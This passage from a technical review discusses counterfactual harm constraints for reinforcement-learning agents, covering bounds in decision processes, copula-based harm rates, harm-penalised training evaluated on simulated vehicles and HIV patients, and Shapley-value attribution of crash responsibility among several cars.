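The same reasoning gives the lower limit on harm in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example. Half of patients on strong antibiotics develop extensively drug-resistant disease, and at most one-sixth of all patients would have died without treatment, so the antibiotics harm at least 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 of patients.

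The clear, scrape and crash probabilities above also bound the expected size of the harm. The learned policy's average severity is 1.1 and the default's is 0.6. Expected harm is lowest, at 0.5, if the episodes that are worst under one policy are also worst under the other. It is highest, at 1.1, if the default would have stayed clear in every episode where the learned policy scraped or crashed.

Recording the conditions of each drive can narrow the range. Suppose half of all drives are on ice, where the learned policy crashes 20% of the time and the default never does. The rest are on dry roads, where the default crashes 20% of the time and the learned policy never does. Both policies still crash in 10% of episodes overall, but the harm rate is exactly 10%. If both policies instead crashed only on ice, each 20% of the time, splitting the data by road condition would leave the range at 0 to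 10%.

The crash rates for the two policies have to come from drives with the same mix of starting states and conditions, which can be arranged, for instance, by random assignment. If a company tests its learned policy mostly in good weather but takes the default policy's crash rate from all weather, the bounds can exclude the true harm, and the company couldn't detect this from the two totals.

### Bounds for a whole decision process

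A drive consists of many steps, and each has its own counterfactual. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate bounds for every step and combine them into a model of the whole episode. They assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly and that no hidden variable affects both the actions and the outcomes.

The direct approach treats each possible value of the noise as a lookup table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. Different causal models assign different probabilities to these tables. A computer can search for the assignments that make a given counterfactual most and least likely, but with two actions, the number of tables grows from 729 for three states to 10²⁰ for ten. Lally and colleagues prove that the search can always be replaced by short formulas.

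Without further assumptions, applying the reasoning about crash rates to the cases that match the record gives only a range for the counterfactual probability. If the observed outcome had probability p and the counterfactual outcome has forecast probability q, the range is from max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) to min(1, q/p). The range is narrow when the observed outcome was nearly certain. For example, p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 give 0.67 to 0.78. When the observed outcome was unlikely, the range can be too wide to be useful. For the crash with p = 0.2, the probability that the default would have stayed clear could be anything from 0 to 1, and the harm anything from 1.5 to 4.

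Lally and colleagues narrow the range by assuming counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that an observed outcome be at least as likely in the counterfactual as in the forecast, and that an outcome that could have occurred but didn't be no more likely. In their example, Gumbel-max raises the probability of such an unobserved outcome from 60% to 65%, which they consider unreasonable.

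With both assumptions, the range of harm for the crash shrinks to between 1.8 and 3.4. However, monotonicity rules out the possibility that harder braking would have turned half of these crashes into scrapes, because the forecast probability of a scrape is only 20%. Excluding this possibility is questionable when outcomes differ in severity along a scale. Lally and colleagues also provide formulas that don't require these assumptions, for experts who doubt them.

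They tested the method on two navigation games, a sepsis simulation and an aircraft control problem. For each of 100 recorded paths in each environment, they looked for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all compatible causal models, and compared it with the best policy under Gumbel-max. In the sepsis simulation, the worst-case reward averaged 1,660 for their policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max policies. In the more random of two grid worlds, the averages were −81 and −230. Their policies maximise worst-case reward, so they had to do at least as well on it, and the useful finding is the size of the gap. In one sepsis case that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

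The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling. For the game Frozen Lake, the calculation took 0.4 seconds instead of 100.

The width of the bounds depended mostly on how random the environment was. The average width was 0.08 in the more predictable grid world and 0.55 in the more random one. Dropping both assumptions increased these averages only to 0.10 and 0.65. However, small uncertainties compound over a long episode. If the probability of avoiding a crash is between 0.9 and 1 at each step, the probability of avoiding one over ten steps is between 0.35 and 1.

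Lally and colleagues used the bounds to find better policies, but a designer could also use them to constrain harm, with the default's actions fixed. A cautious designer would use the highest harm the bounds allow. A policy that copies a deterministic default would still have zero harm, because the formulas always return the observed outcome when the state and action match the record. Once the two policies act differently, the upper bound may include harm that the agent did not cause.

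The same researchers later dropped the requirement for exact probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability from recorded paths. It then finds counterfactual bounds that hold for every set of probabilities within the intervals and every compatible causal model that satisfies the two assumptions. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the bounds are valid with at least 90% confidence.

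The researchers checked the method by estimating the value of a good policy from paths that a worse policy had produced. In the more predictable grid world, the good policy's true value was 333.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 simulated paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
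| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data brought the width down towards 138 but not below it, because the rest of the uncertainty is about the causal model. With 100,000 paths, the policies found by this method had nearly the same worst-case value in Frozen Lake as those found from exact probabilities (34.6 compared with 34.7). Policies from a Gumbel-max version averaged −4.8. Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many actions would have had to change to reach a given result.

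The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible. If the model leaves out a sudden loss of grip, the confidence intervals won't account for it, however much data there is. If the bounds fail to contain the known result in a test like the one in the table, that suggests this kind of error, but passing the test doesn't prove that the causal assumptions are right.

### Assuming a correlation between the outcomes

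Li and colleagues use a more direct method for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as a patient's response to treatment. They can use data to estimate the distribution of outcomes for each action in a given state, provided no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. But the data don't determine how the outcomes of two actions are related in the same case. They specify this relationship with a copula, a function that joins two distributions into a joint one, and a correlation ρ that the analyst chooses.

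With a Gaussian copula and normally distributed outcomes, where higher is better, the harm rate has a simple formula:

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes. A higher correlation makes this difference less variable, so an action that is better on average is less likely to turn out worse in a particular case.

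Suppose the chosen action has a mean of 1, the reference action has a mean of 0.5, and both variances are 1. The table gives the harm rate and the harm value (the average loss, counting cases without harm as zero).

| Assumed correlation ρ | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The data are the same in every row. Between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9, the harm rate falls by almost two-thirds and the harm value by more than 90%, so the choice of ρ matters even more when harm is measured by its size. Both measures approach zero as ρ approaches 1.

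Because data cannot determine ρ, Li and colleagues recommend varying it over a plausible range. For driving, a developer could estimate this range by running both policies in a simulator with the same noise and measuring how closely their outcomes agree. Reporting the value of ρ at which a decision would change also helps. With a maximum acceptable harm rate of 20%, for example, the action in the table would pass only if ρ were above about 0.82.

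The normal distribution describes collisions poorly, since they are absent from most drives and severe in a few. A copula can join distributions of other shapes, but the Gaussian copula treats very extreme outcomes as nearly independent unless ρ is 1. The Gaussian copula could therefore overstate harm when the same patch of ice would make both policies crash.

The estimate also covers only the immediate outcome of each action. A truck moving at 12 metres per second with a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared needs 14.4 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from a wall and doesn't brake, a second later it has only 3 metres left and can't avoid a crash. But it hasn't hit anything yet, so the estimate assigns no harm to the decision not to brake. To attribute the crash to that decision, the outcome at each step has to include later consequences, and the correlation then has to be between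 two whole futures instead of two immediate results.

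## Training a policy under a harm constraint

Two methods use estimates of harm to change what the agent learns. Vaskov and colleagues train in a simulator, where they can replay the default policy from any moment of a drive. Li and colleagues train on a fixed set of records and can't replay events, so they subtract an estimated harm from each recorded outcome before training begins.

### One round of training in a simulator

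The simulator method repeats the same round 15,000 times:

1. Thousands of simulated vehicles follow the current policy for 24 steps. The program stores each state, action, reward and violation score, along with the noise.
2. From every visited state, the program runs the default policy for N steps under the recorded noise.
3. Neural networks called critics estimate what would follow once the recorded and replayed steps run out.
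4. The program compares the two policies' scores at each state, with the clipping described earlier, to get the harm.
5. It updates the policy to earn more reward and cause less harm, and updates the critics to fit the new data.
6. It raises the Lagrange multiplier if any harm remains.

A critic predicts how the rest of an episode will go from the current state. The method trains separate critics for the reward, the learned policy's violations, the default policy's violations and the harm.

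Suppose a truck is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. Its violation score is its impact speed, and the default is full braking. The truck coasts for two half-second steps, then brakes fully and hits the wall at 5 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall | What the truck does | Default's score from here | Learned policy's score | Harm |
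|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 m | Coasts | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 12.5 m | Coasts | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 7.5 m | Brakes fully | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary penalty would record an impact of 5 in all three rows. The harm is zero in the last row because the crash was already unavoidable and the truck did what the default would have done. Coasting at 17.5 metres was not a mistake, since the truck could still have stopped by braking half a second later. It gets a harm of 5 here only because a mistake followed it. Over many runs, some trucks coast at 17.5 metres and brake at 12.5, so the average harm for each step separates the harmless one from the harmful one.

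### Estimating a maximum step by step

The constraint limits the largest harm in an episode, and the violation scores are also maximums. The largest score from now on is the greater of the current score and the largest score from the next step on, so a program can calculate it backwards from the end of a drive. The replay method calculates its blended estimate this way, giving weight m to the recorded or replayed steps and 1 − m to the critic's prediction. Earlier methods that used a maximum relied on the critic after a single step, which corresponds to m = 0. Vaskov and colleagues extended the estimate to several steps.

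Looking further ahead also reduces how much the estimate understates the largest future score. A critic predicts an average, and the maximum of an average can be lower than the average of a maximum. Suppose the current score is −1, and a patch of road that the vehicle can't yet observe will lead to a score of 4 (a crash) or −8 with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the largest score will be 4 or −1, which averages 1.5. Before the vehicle reaches the patch, the critic predicts −2, so the estimate with m = 0 is max{−1, −2} = −1, which doesn't reflect the 50% chance of a crash. With m = 0.5 the estimate averages 0, and it approaches 1.5 as m approaches 1.

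The harm estimate has the same form. If h(s) is the harm at one state, the largest harm from that state on is

V̂ₕ(s) = max{h(s), γ[m·V̂ₕ(s′) + (1 − m)·Vₕ(s′)]}

Here s′ is the next state, the term weighted by m comes from the steps already run, and the term weighted by 1 − m comes from the critic. The published formula has a minus sign between these two terms instead of a plus, which is almost certainly a misprint. Suppose the current state has no harm, but a harm of 4 is certain at the next state and the critic predicts it correctly. With m = 0.5 and no discounting, the plus sign gives the correct estimate of 2 + 2 = 4, while the minus sign gives 2 − 2 = 0 and misses the coming harm. Implementations should therefore use the plus sign.

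### Updating the policy and the multiplier

The policy update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy is a neural network that outputs an average value for each control, such as acceleration, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around that average. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

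The advantage measures how much better or worse an action turned out. At each step, the critic's error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward plus the forecast for the next state, minus the forecast for the current one. The advantage A adds the errors from this step and later ones, with weights that shrink over time. PPO then maximises the average of

min{kA, clip(k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A}

where k is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the agent took it, and the clip keeps k within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2, making a good action 20% more likely improves the objective, but going beyond 20% adds nothing. This removes the incentive for large changes, which are risky because the data describe the old policy's behaviour. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best run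 scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without any limit.

Vaskov and colleagues bring harm into PPO by changing the advantage:

A = Aᵣ − λ(V̂ₕ − Vₕ)

Aᵣ is the ordinary reward advantage, λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and the bracket is the harm that followed the action minus the harm the critic predicted. An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward advantage of 3, a cost advantage of 0.8 and a multiplier of 2. The combined advantage is 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4, so training makes the action more likely. If the multiplier is above 3.75, the combined advantage is negative and training makes the action less likely. The objective also includes a small bonus for randomness, so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

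The multiplier then rises in proportion to the remaining harm and, with a harm limit of zero, never falls. Vaskov and colleagues also increased the rate at which it changes as training went on, which speeds up training but gives more weight to late errors in the harm estimate. If a policy had got worse by the end of training, they used the saved version with the fewest violations, breaking ties by the highest success rate.

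A quadratic penalty might make this process steadier. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on multiplier networks, add a penalty on the square of the violation, which rises as soon as the violation does, while the multiplier is still adjusting. But it would do little about the small harms left at the end of training, because the square of a small number is even smaller.

### The rover

Vaskov and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a rover drives through a U-shaped corridor and must stop within half a metre of a goal. It controls its acceleration and wheel angle, and receives noisy readings of its position, speed and the road's friction. Each episode lasts up to 100 steps of half a second. The default, which brakes while steering to the centre, fails from about half of the random starts.

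The experiment compared ten constraints, using each to train a policy with PPO, a multiplier and the same settings. For four of the constraints, training starts only from states chosen to be safe, with the rover at rest in the middle of the corridor. These four are two published methods, Direct Behavior Specification and Instantaneous Constrained RL, and two versions of the ordinary zero limit. For the other six, training also starts from states in which the default would fail. Two of these limit violations to the default's average, two limit the treatment effect, and two limit the harm. In each pair, one version penalises size and the other penalises probability.

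The researchers ran each trained policy from 20,000 random starts and reported four measures:

- **Recall** is the share of starts where the default stays safe from which the learned policy also stays safe.
- **Discovery rate** measures how often the learned policy stays safe where the default does not.
- **Success** is the share of starts where the default stays safe from which the learned policy reaches its goal safely.
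- **Probability of harm** is how often the learned policy does worse than the default under the same noise.

| Constraint on the rover | Recall | Discovery rate | Success | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification, safe starts | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL, safe starts | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Zero limit on size, safe starts | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
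| Zero limit on probability, safe starts | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Default's average, size | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Default's average, probability | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Treatment effect, size | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Treatment effect, probability | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Harm, size | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Harm, probability | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

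Penalising the probability of harm gave the best result, with a recall of 0.99 compared with 0.97 for the best constraint that makes no state-by-state comparison. Across the roughly 10,000 starts where the default stays safe, that is about 100 avoidable violations instead of 300. Penalising the size of harm was no better than several simpler constraints. Penalising the treatment effect on probability was nearly as safe, but in 9% of starts the rover stayed safe without reaching its goal.

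### The tractor-trailer

In the other task, a tractor must park its trailer in a variety of spots. The agent controls the tractor's acceleration and steering rate, and detects obstacles by measuring distances along a set of rays. The trailer's wheelbase, which affects how it turns, varies at random, and the agent can't observe it. Episodes last up to 300 steps. The default, full braking with the steering held, fails from 22% of starts. In the safe starts, the vehicle's speed is set to zero.

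| Constraint on the tractor-trailer | Recall | Discovery rate | Success | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification, safe starts | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL, safe starts | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Zero limit on size, safe starts | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Zero limit on probability, safe starts | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
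| Default's average, size | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Default's average, probability | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Treatment effect, size | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Treatment effect, probability | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Harm, size | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Harm, probability | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

Constraining the size of harm worked better here, reducing the probability of harm to 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the best ordinary constraint, the zero limit on probability. The two had the same recall, so the improvement must come from starts where the default also crashes. If the probability of harm covers all starts, avoidable violations contribute about 5 percentage points to both figures (6% of 78%), leaving about 6 points for the harm constraint and 11 for the zero limit. On that assumption, the learned policy did worse than the default in about 30% of the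 starts where the default crashed under the harm constraint, and in about half of them under the zero limit.

In this task, the harm constraint mainly made crashes milder when the default could not avoid them. The policy trained with the zero limit always started from rest during training, so it probably had little practice in such states. The policy trained on the size of harm also had fewer violations than the others at every level of severity.

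Limiting the size of violations to the default policy's average gave the worst recall, 0.80, even though training satisfied that constraint. This can happen because the constraint applies to an average over starting states.

### Why the best version differs between the tasks

The ranking of the two harm constraints depends on how easily the agent can reach zero harm. For the tractor-trailer, zero harm can require exactly the maximum braking, which an agent that samples its actions rarely chooses. This affects training when the truck starts 6 metres from a wall at 10 metres per second.

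| Braking (m/s²) | Impact speed (m/s) | Size of harm | Any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (default) | 6.3 | 0 | No |
| 4.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.7 | Yes |

A penalty on the size of the harm rewards the agent for improving from 3.0 to 4.9, but a penalty on its probability is the same for both values. The rover's score depends only on distance, and Vaskov and colleagues explain that the rover can more easily reach zero harm by steering towards the centre. When the agent can reach zero harm, a yes-or-no penalty probably helps, because it stays at full strength until no violation remains.

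The tractor-trailer result favours penalising the size of the harm, and it is the more relevant result for road vehicles, where the speed of an impact matters a great deal. But in either task, a designer who chose the wrong version would have gained little or nothing over an ordinary constraint, so it is worth training both versions.

### What the experiments leave open

The replays added little training time in these simulators. The rover experiment used 3,000 vehicles and about 1.1 billion driven steps in total, with five replayed steps for each driven step. The replays and extra critics lengthened training by only 5%. They lengthened it by 25% for the tractor-trailer, which used 10,000 vehicles and four replayed steps per driven step. If a replayed step takes as long as a driven one, simulation can have taken only about 1% of the rover's ordinary training time. With a detailed simulator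 that took up half of the ordinary training time, five replays per step would make training 3.5 times as long.

The safety gains are less certain than they appear in the tables, which give one figure per method and no spread across training runs. A difference of one or two percentage points could therefore be due to chance. Two of the measures also favour the harm constraints. One is the probability of harm, which one of the constraints uses directly in training. The other is recall, which counts only starts where the default succeeds. The comparison of severity is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the default.

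The experiments also don't test the main argument for the method, which is that an ordinary constraint makes the multiplier grow without limit when some violations are unavoidable. None of the ten methods combines the ordinary zero limit with starts outside the kernel, so the results show that the harm constraint works with such starts, but not how badly the usual approach would have failed.

Vaskov and colleagues had access to all the simulator's noise, designed both defaults by hand and used only one learning agent in each environment. They did not compare their method with shields, the obvious alternative for a company that already has a good backup policy. They preferred constraints for simulation because shields limit exploration and simulated crashes cause no damage.

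Replaying several fallback policies would reduce the dependence on a single hand-made default. *XMind* (2026), a method for driving with large language models, does this when it evaluates past decisions. It restores the state saved before a decision, tries each available action for one interval and then hands control to a fallback policy. One fallback follows the car ahead and the other always takes the least risky option. The method tests every action under the same four traffic conditions, and an action is recoverable under a condition if either fallback avoids a collision.

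A harm constraint could likewise compare the agent with the best of several defaults. But the best default may depend on conditions the agent can't identify, in which case the constraint might penalise a crash that no driver could have known how to avoid.

### Training from records

Li and colleagues designed their method for the many organisations that have records but no simulator. A hospital, for example, can't replay a patient's year with a different drug. The method has two stages, and only the first involves harm.

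In the first stage, the method estimates the mean and variance of the outcome for each action in each state. It does so by fitting one model to the recorded outcomes and another to the squared errors. It puts these estimates into the copula formula to get the harm rate, and then replaces each recorded outcome Y with

R = Y − β × harm rate

where β is a fixed weight. The harm rate compares the recorded action with a reference action, so the reference action itself has no penalty.

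The assumed correlation ρ between the two outcomes affects which action the policy chooses. In the earlier example, the chosen action had a mean outcome of 1 and the reference action 0.5. If ρ = 0, the harm rate is 0.36, so the penalty outweighs the chosen action's advantage once β exceeds about 1.4. If ρ = 0.9, the harm rate is 0.13, and β would have to exceed 3.8 for the penalty to outweigh that advantage. With β = 3, the immediate outcomes therefore favour the reference action if ρ = 0 and the chosen action if ρ = 0.9.

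The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard method for learning from records. It estimates Q(x, a), the total discounted outcome of taking action a in state x and then acting as well as possible:

1. Start with Q = 0 everywhere.
2. For each record, add the penalised outcome to γ times the highest Q available in the next state.
3. Fit a model that predicts these totals from the state and action, and use it as the new Q.
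4. Repeat, then choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

Each repetition of fitted Q-iteration accounts for one more step. If every penalised outcome were 1 and γ were 0.9, the estimates would be 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. Because the penalty is already in the data, a developer could replace fitted Q-iteration with another method for learning from recorded data.

β works like a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. Li and colleagues show that the best policy for a given β also earns the highest outcome among policies that do no more harm than it does. The designer only finds out how much harm that is after training. To meet a target, such as a harm rate of 5%, the designer has to train with several values of β and compare the results.

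### What the guarantees assume

Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, which is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the same β. The bound has three terms. The first is proportional to the error in the estimated harm rate and to 1/(1 − γ)². The second, due to having only n records, shrinks roughly as log(n)/√n and is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³. The third, due to stopping after K repetitions, shrinks as γᴷ.

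With γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, the first two multipliers are 100 and 1,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how errors shrink than for predicting how large they will be. The published limit also omits β from its first part. Because the method multiplies the harm rate by β, doubling β to be safer also doubles the effect of any error in the harm rate.

A further theorem bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best policy for the same β. The learned policy can still do a lot of harm if β is small, because the best policy for that β may itself do a lot.

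The last step of that proof appears to omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Suppose the learned policy makes one mistake at the start, and the patient then suffers harm at every later step while both policies choose the same actions. The discounted harm adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, but that step of the proof allows only 2. With the factor included, harm still approaches the best policy's level as regret shrinks, but the bound is looser than the published one.

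Both theorems need several assumptions about the data:

- The recorded state contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and what followed.
- The copula and its correlation are correct, and the estimated harm rate is close to the true one in every state.
- Outcomes are bounded, and the records cover the available actions well enough to estimate Q.
- Q is a weighted sum of known features, and remains one after each repetition.

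The theorem on harm also assumes that near-ties for the best action are rare. In a near-tie, a tiny estimation error can change which action the policy chooses, and the two actions can differ greatly in harm even though their values are nearly equal.

The experiments departed from these assumptions by using a small neural network for Q instead of a weighted sum. The network had a single hidden layer of 64 units, and all computations ran on one Apple computer with 18 gigabytes of memory.

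### Results on simulated and synthetic patients

Li and colleagues first used two simulated decision problems in which they knew the true outcomes. In the linear problem, a policy trained without a harm penalty had a discounted outcome of 2.304 and an average harm of 0.126.

| Weight β | Outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
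| 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

A small penalty removed almost half of the harm and lowered the outcome by only 2%. Beyond β = 0.5, harm stopped falling but the outcome kept getting worse, and by β = 0.7 it was below the 1.548 that random choices achieved. High penalties worked better in the nonlinear problem, where raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 cut harm from 0.067 to 0.035 and lowered the outcome from 3.741 to 3.380.

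The harm figures need some caution because the published formula for average harm adds up the loss that the non-reference action would cause in each visited state, whether or not the policy chose that action. If the calculations followed that formula, a policy that always chose the reference action would still have a positive harm score. This might explain why harm stops falling at 0.043.

The larger test used five years of monthly records from the 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. Li and colleagues grouped the drugs into four possible treatments and chose one as the reference. Without a harm penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. The table shows the results with the penalty.

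| Weight β | Outcome, ρ = 0 | Harm rate, ρ = 0 | Outcome, ρ = 0.5 | Harm rate, ρ = 0.5 | Outcome, ρ = 1 | Harm rate, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 5.317 | 0.126 | 5.701 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 5.085 | 0.109 | 5.246 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 | 4.901 | 0.065 | 5.066 | 0.077 |

With ρ = 0 and β = 7, the harm rate fell by 76% and the outcome by 16%. The outcome was still well above the 3.345 estimated for the historical treatments.

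The table can't show how sensitive the measured harm is to the assumed correlation ρ. The harm rate of the policy trained without a penalty is 0.268 for every value of ρ, and the harm rates for random and historical treatment don't change either. The harm-rate formula depends on ρ, so the estimate for the same policy should normally change with it. The researchers may have evaluated these policies at a single value of ρ.

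The evaluation also scores individual months rather than a full course of treatment. It averages over only the months in which the recorded treatment matches the learned policy's choice, and gives more weight to treatments that were rarer overall. The patients' conditions in those months are the result of the historical treatments. A policy that changed treatment from the start would soon lead to different conditions.

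In *The Health Gym*, Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022) generated the records with a neural network trained on data from 8,916 people. Most variables closely matched the real data, but the distribution of viral load, a key measure of whether treatment is working, failed their main statistical test.

Kuo and colleagues also trained one agent on the real records and another on the synthetic ones, and the two sometimes recommended different drugs. The agent trained on synthetic records chose one combination 24% of the time, while the agent trained on real records never chose it. The researchers suggest that the data may lack important factors, such as whether patients took their medicine and the genetic make-up of the virus. If so, it is wrong to assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant.

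The choice of reference treatment makes the harm rate hard to interpret. If the drug codes follow the order of Kuo and colleagues' list, the reference includes one of two drugs that together appear in less than 10% of the records. A harm rate of 0.065 would then be relative to an uncommon treatment, and readers could learn little from it about harm compared with usual care.

Finally, the method measures harm one month at a time. If a drug allows resistance to develop and treatment fails a year later, training takes the failure into account because it lowers the policy's long-term outcome, but the method doesn't count the failure as harm from the original choice.

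### Choosing between the two methods

The methods make different demands on a developer.

| | Vaskov and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of experience | A simulator whose noise the program can read | A fixed set of records |
| What harm compares | Whole futures under two policies | Immediate outcomes of two actions |
| Weight on harm | Rises while any harm remains | Fixed before training |
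| Main untestable assumption | None about the noise, if the simulator is accurate | The correlation between outcomes |
| Computing needed | Billions of simulated steps | One personal computer |

The simulator method is the better choice for vehicles. A driving mistake often causes damage several seconds later, which a comparison of immediate outcomes misses. Crashes are also too rare in ordinary driving records for reliable estimates of how they vary. The method for records suits problems where each decision has a prompt, measurable result and where experimenting on people would be unethical.

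The simulator method fails when the simulator is wrong. A developer can find such errors by, for example, comparing simulated braking distances with real ones. But when records omit something important, further analysis of those records may not reveal the omission.

In the simulator method, small estimation errors can keep raising the multiplier on harm until the agent gives up useful reward to remove harm that isn't real. Saving earlier versions of the policy, as Vaskov and colleagues did, offers some protection. A fixed weight cannot rise this way, but it may leave some harm. Even at the highest weight in the HIV test, in an estimated 6.5% to 7.7% of decisions the policy chose a treatment that did worse than the reference.

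## Dividing responsibility when several vehicles interact

Both training methods compare one agent with its default and treat everything else as part of its environment. That works for a truck approaching a wall, but at a junction, whether one car's braking would have prevented a crash can depend on what the other car does.

Suppose two automated cars reach a junction together, neither brakes, and they collide. Braking is the default action for both. A one-at-a-time counterfactual changes one car's action to braking and leaves the other's unchanged. In the table, a harm of 1 means the change would have prevented the crash.

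| Who could have prevented the crash | Harm by car 1 | Harm by car 2 | Total | Harm if both actions change together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either car alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only both cars together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only car 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the most serious failure. It can arise if neither car can stop before its front enters the junction, so that if only one stops, the other hits it. Each policy then does no harm given what the other does, so a harm constraint does not require either policy to change. Both cars get the same score as in an unavoidable crash.

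The first row has the opposite fault, since it counts one crash twice. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found both faults in a game where four agents do well only if enough of them switch to a different action. Blame calculated by changing one agent's action at a time added up to more than the total loss when one switch was enough, and was zero when two were needed.

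The other car may react to the first car, so a replay shouldn't treat the other car's choices as exogenous noise. The simulator should rerun the other car's policy with the same random draws instead of copying its recorded movements.

### Sharing out the avoidable part of a crash

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) handle joint actions by considering groups of agents. An agent is responsible for a crash if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the crash, and the other members' strategies would not guarantee it on their own. This covers the second row of the table. If car 1 doesn't brake, a crash is certain whatever car 2 does, so car 1 is responsible, and car 2 is responsible for the same reason.

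To measure the degree of responsibility, let v(A) be the lowest crash probability that the other agents could achieve together if the agents in group A kept to their strategies. Adding an agent to the group raises v by that agent's contribution. The contribution depends on which agents are already in the group, so Mu and Najib average it over every order in which the agents could join. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result.

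Their example is a snowy junction. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 fails with probability 0.6. The cars collide only if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes:

- With both strategies fixed, the crash is certain, so v = 1.
- With only car 1's strategy fixed, car 2 brakes and fails with probability 0.6, so v = 0.6.
- With only car 2's strategy fixed, v = 0.2.
- With neither fixed, both cars brake, and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.6, so v = 0.12.

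Car 1's share is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. Car 2's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because the remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash that braking could not have prevented. Mu and Najib prove that the total always equals the avoidable probability. A one-at-a-time comparison would give 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to more than the probability of the crash.

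In the four cases of the first table, the Shapley shares are a half each, a half each, all to car 1, and zero.

Car 1 has the larger share because it was better able to stop. That seems fair to the drivers, but it gives a manufacturer an incentive to fit poorer brakes. If car 1's brakes were as poor as car 2's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou and Singla, 2022) argues that a method should account for an agent's ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility. For brakes, a simple remedy is to calculate the shares using the stopping power that a roadworthy car should have.

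The shares also differ from counterfactual harm in two ways. First, they compare each group with the best that the other agents could do together, rather than with a chosen default. A designer could change this by having every car outside the group follow its default policy. Second, v is a forecast from the starting state, so the shares apply to strategies rather than to particular crashes. A car that brakes on half of its approaches gets the same share whether or not it braked before a given crash.

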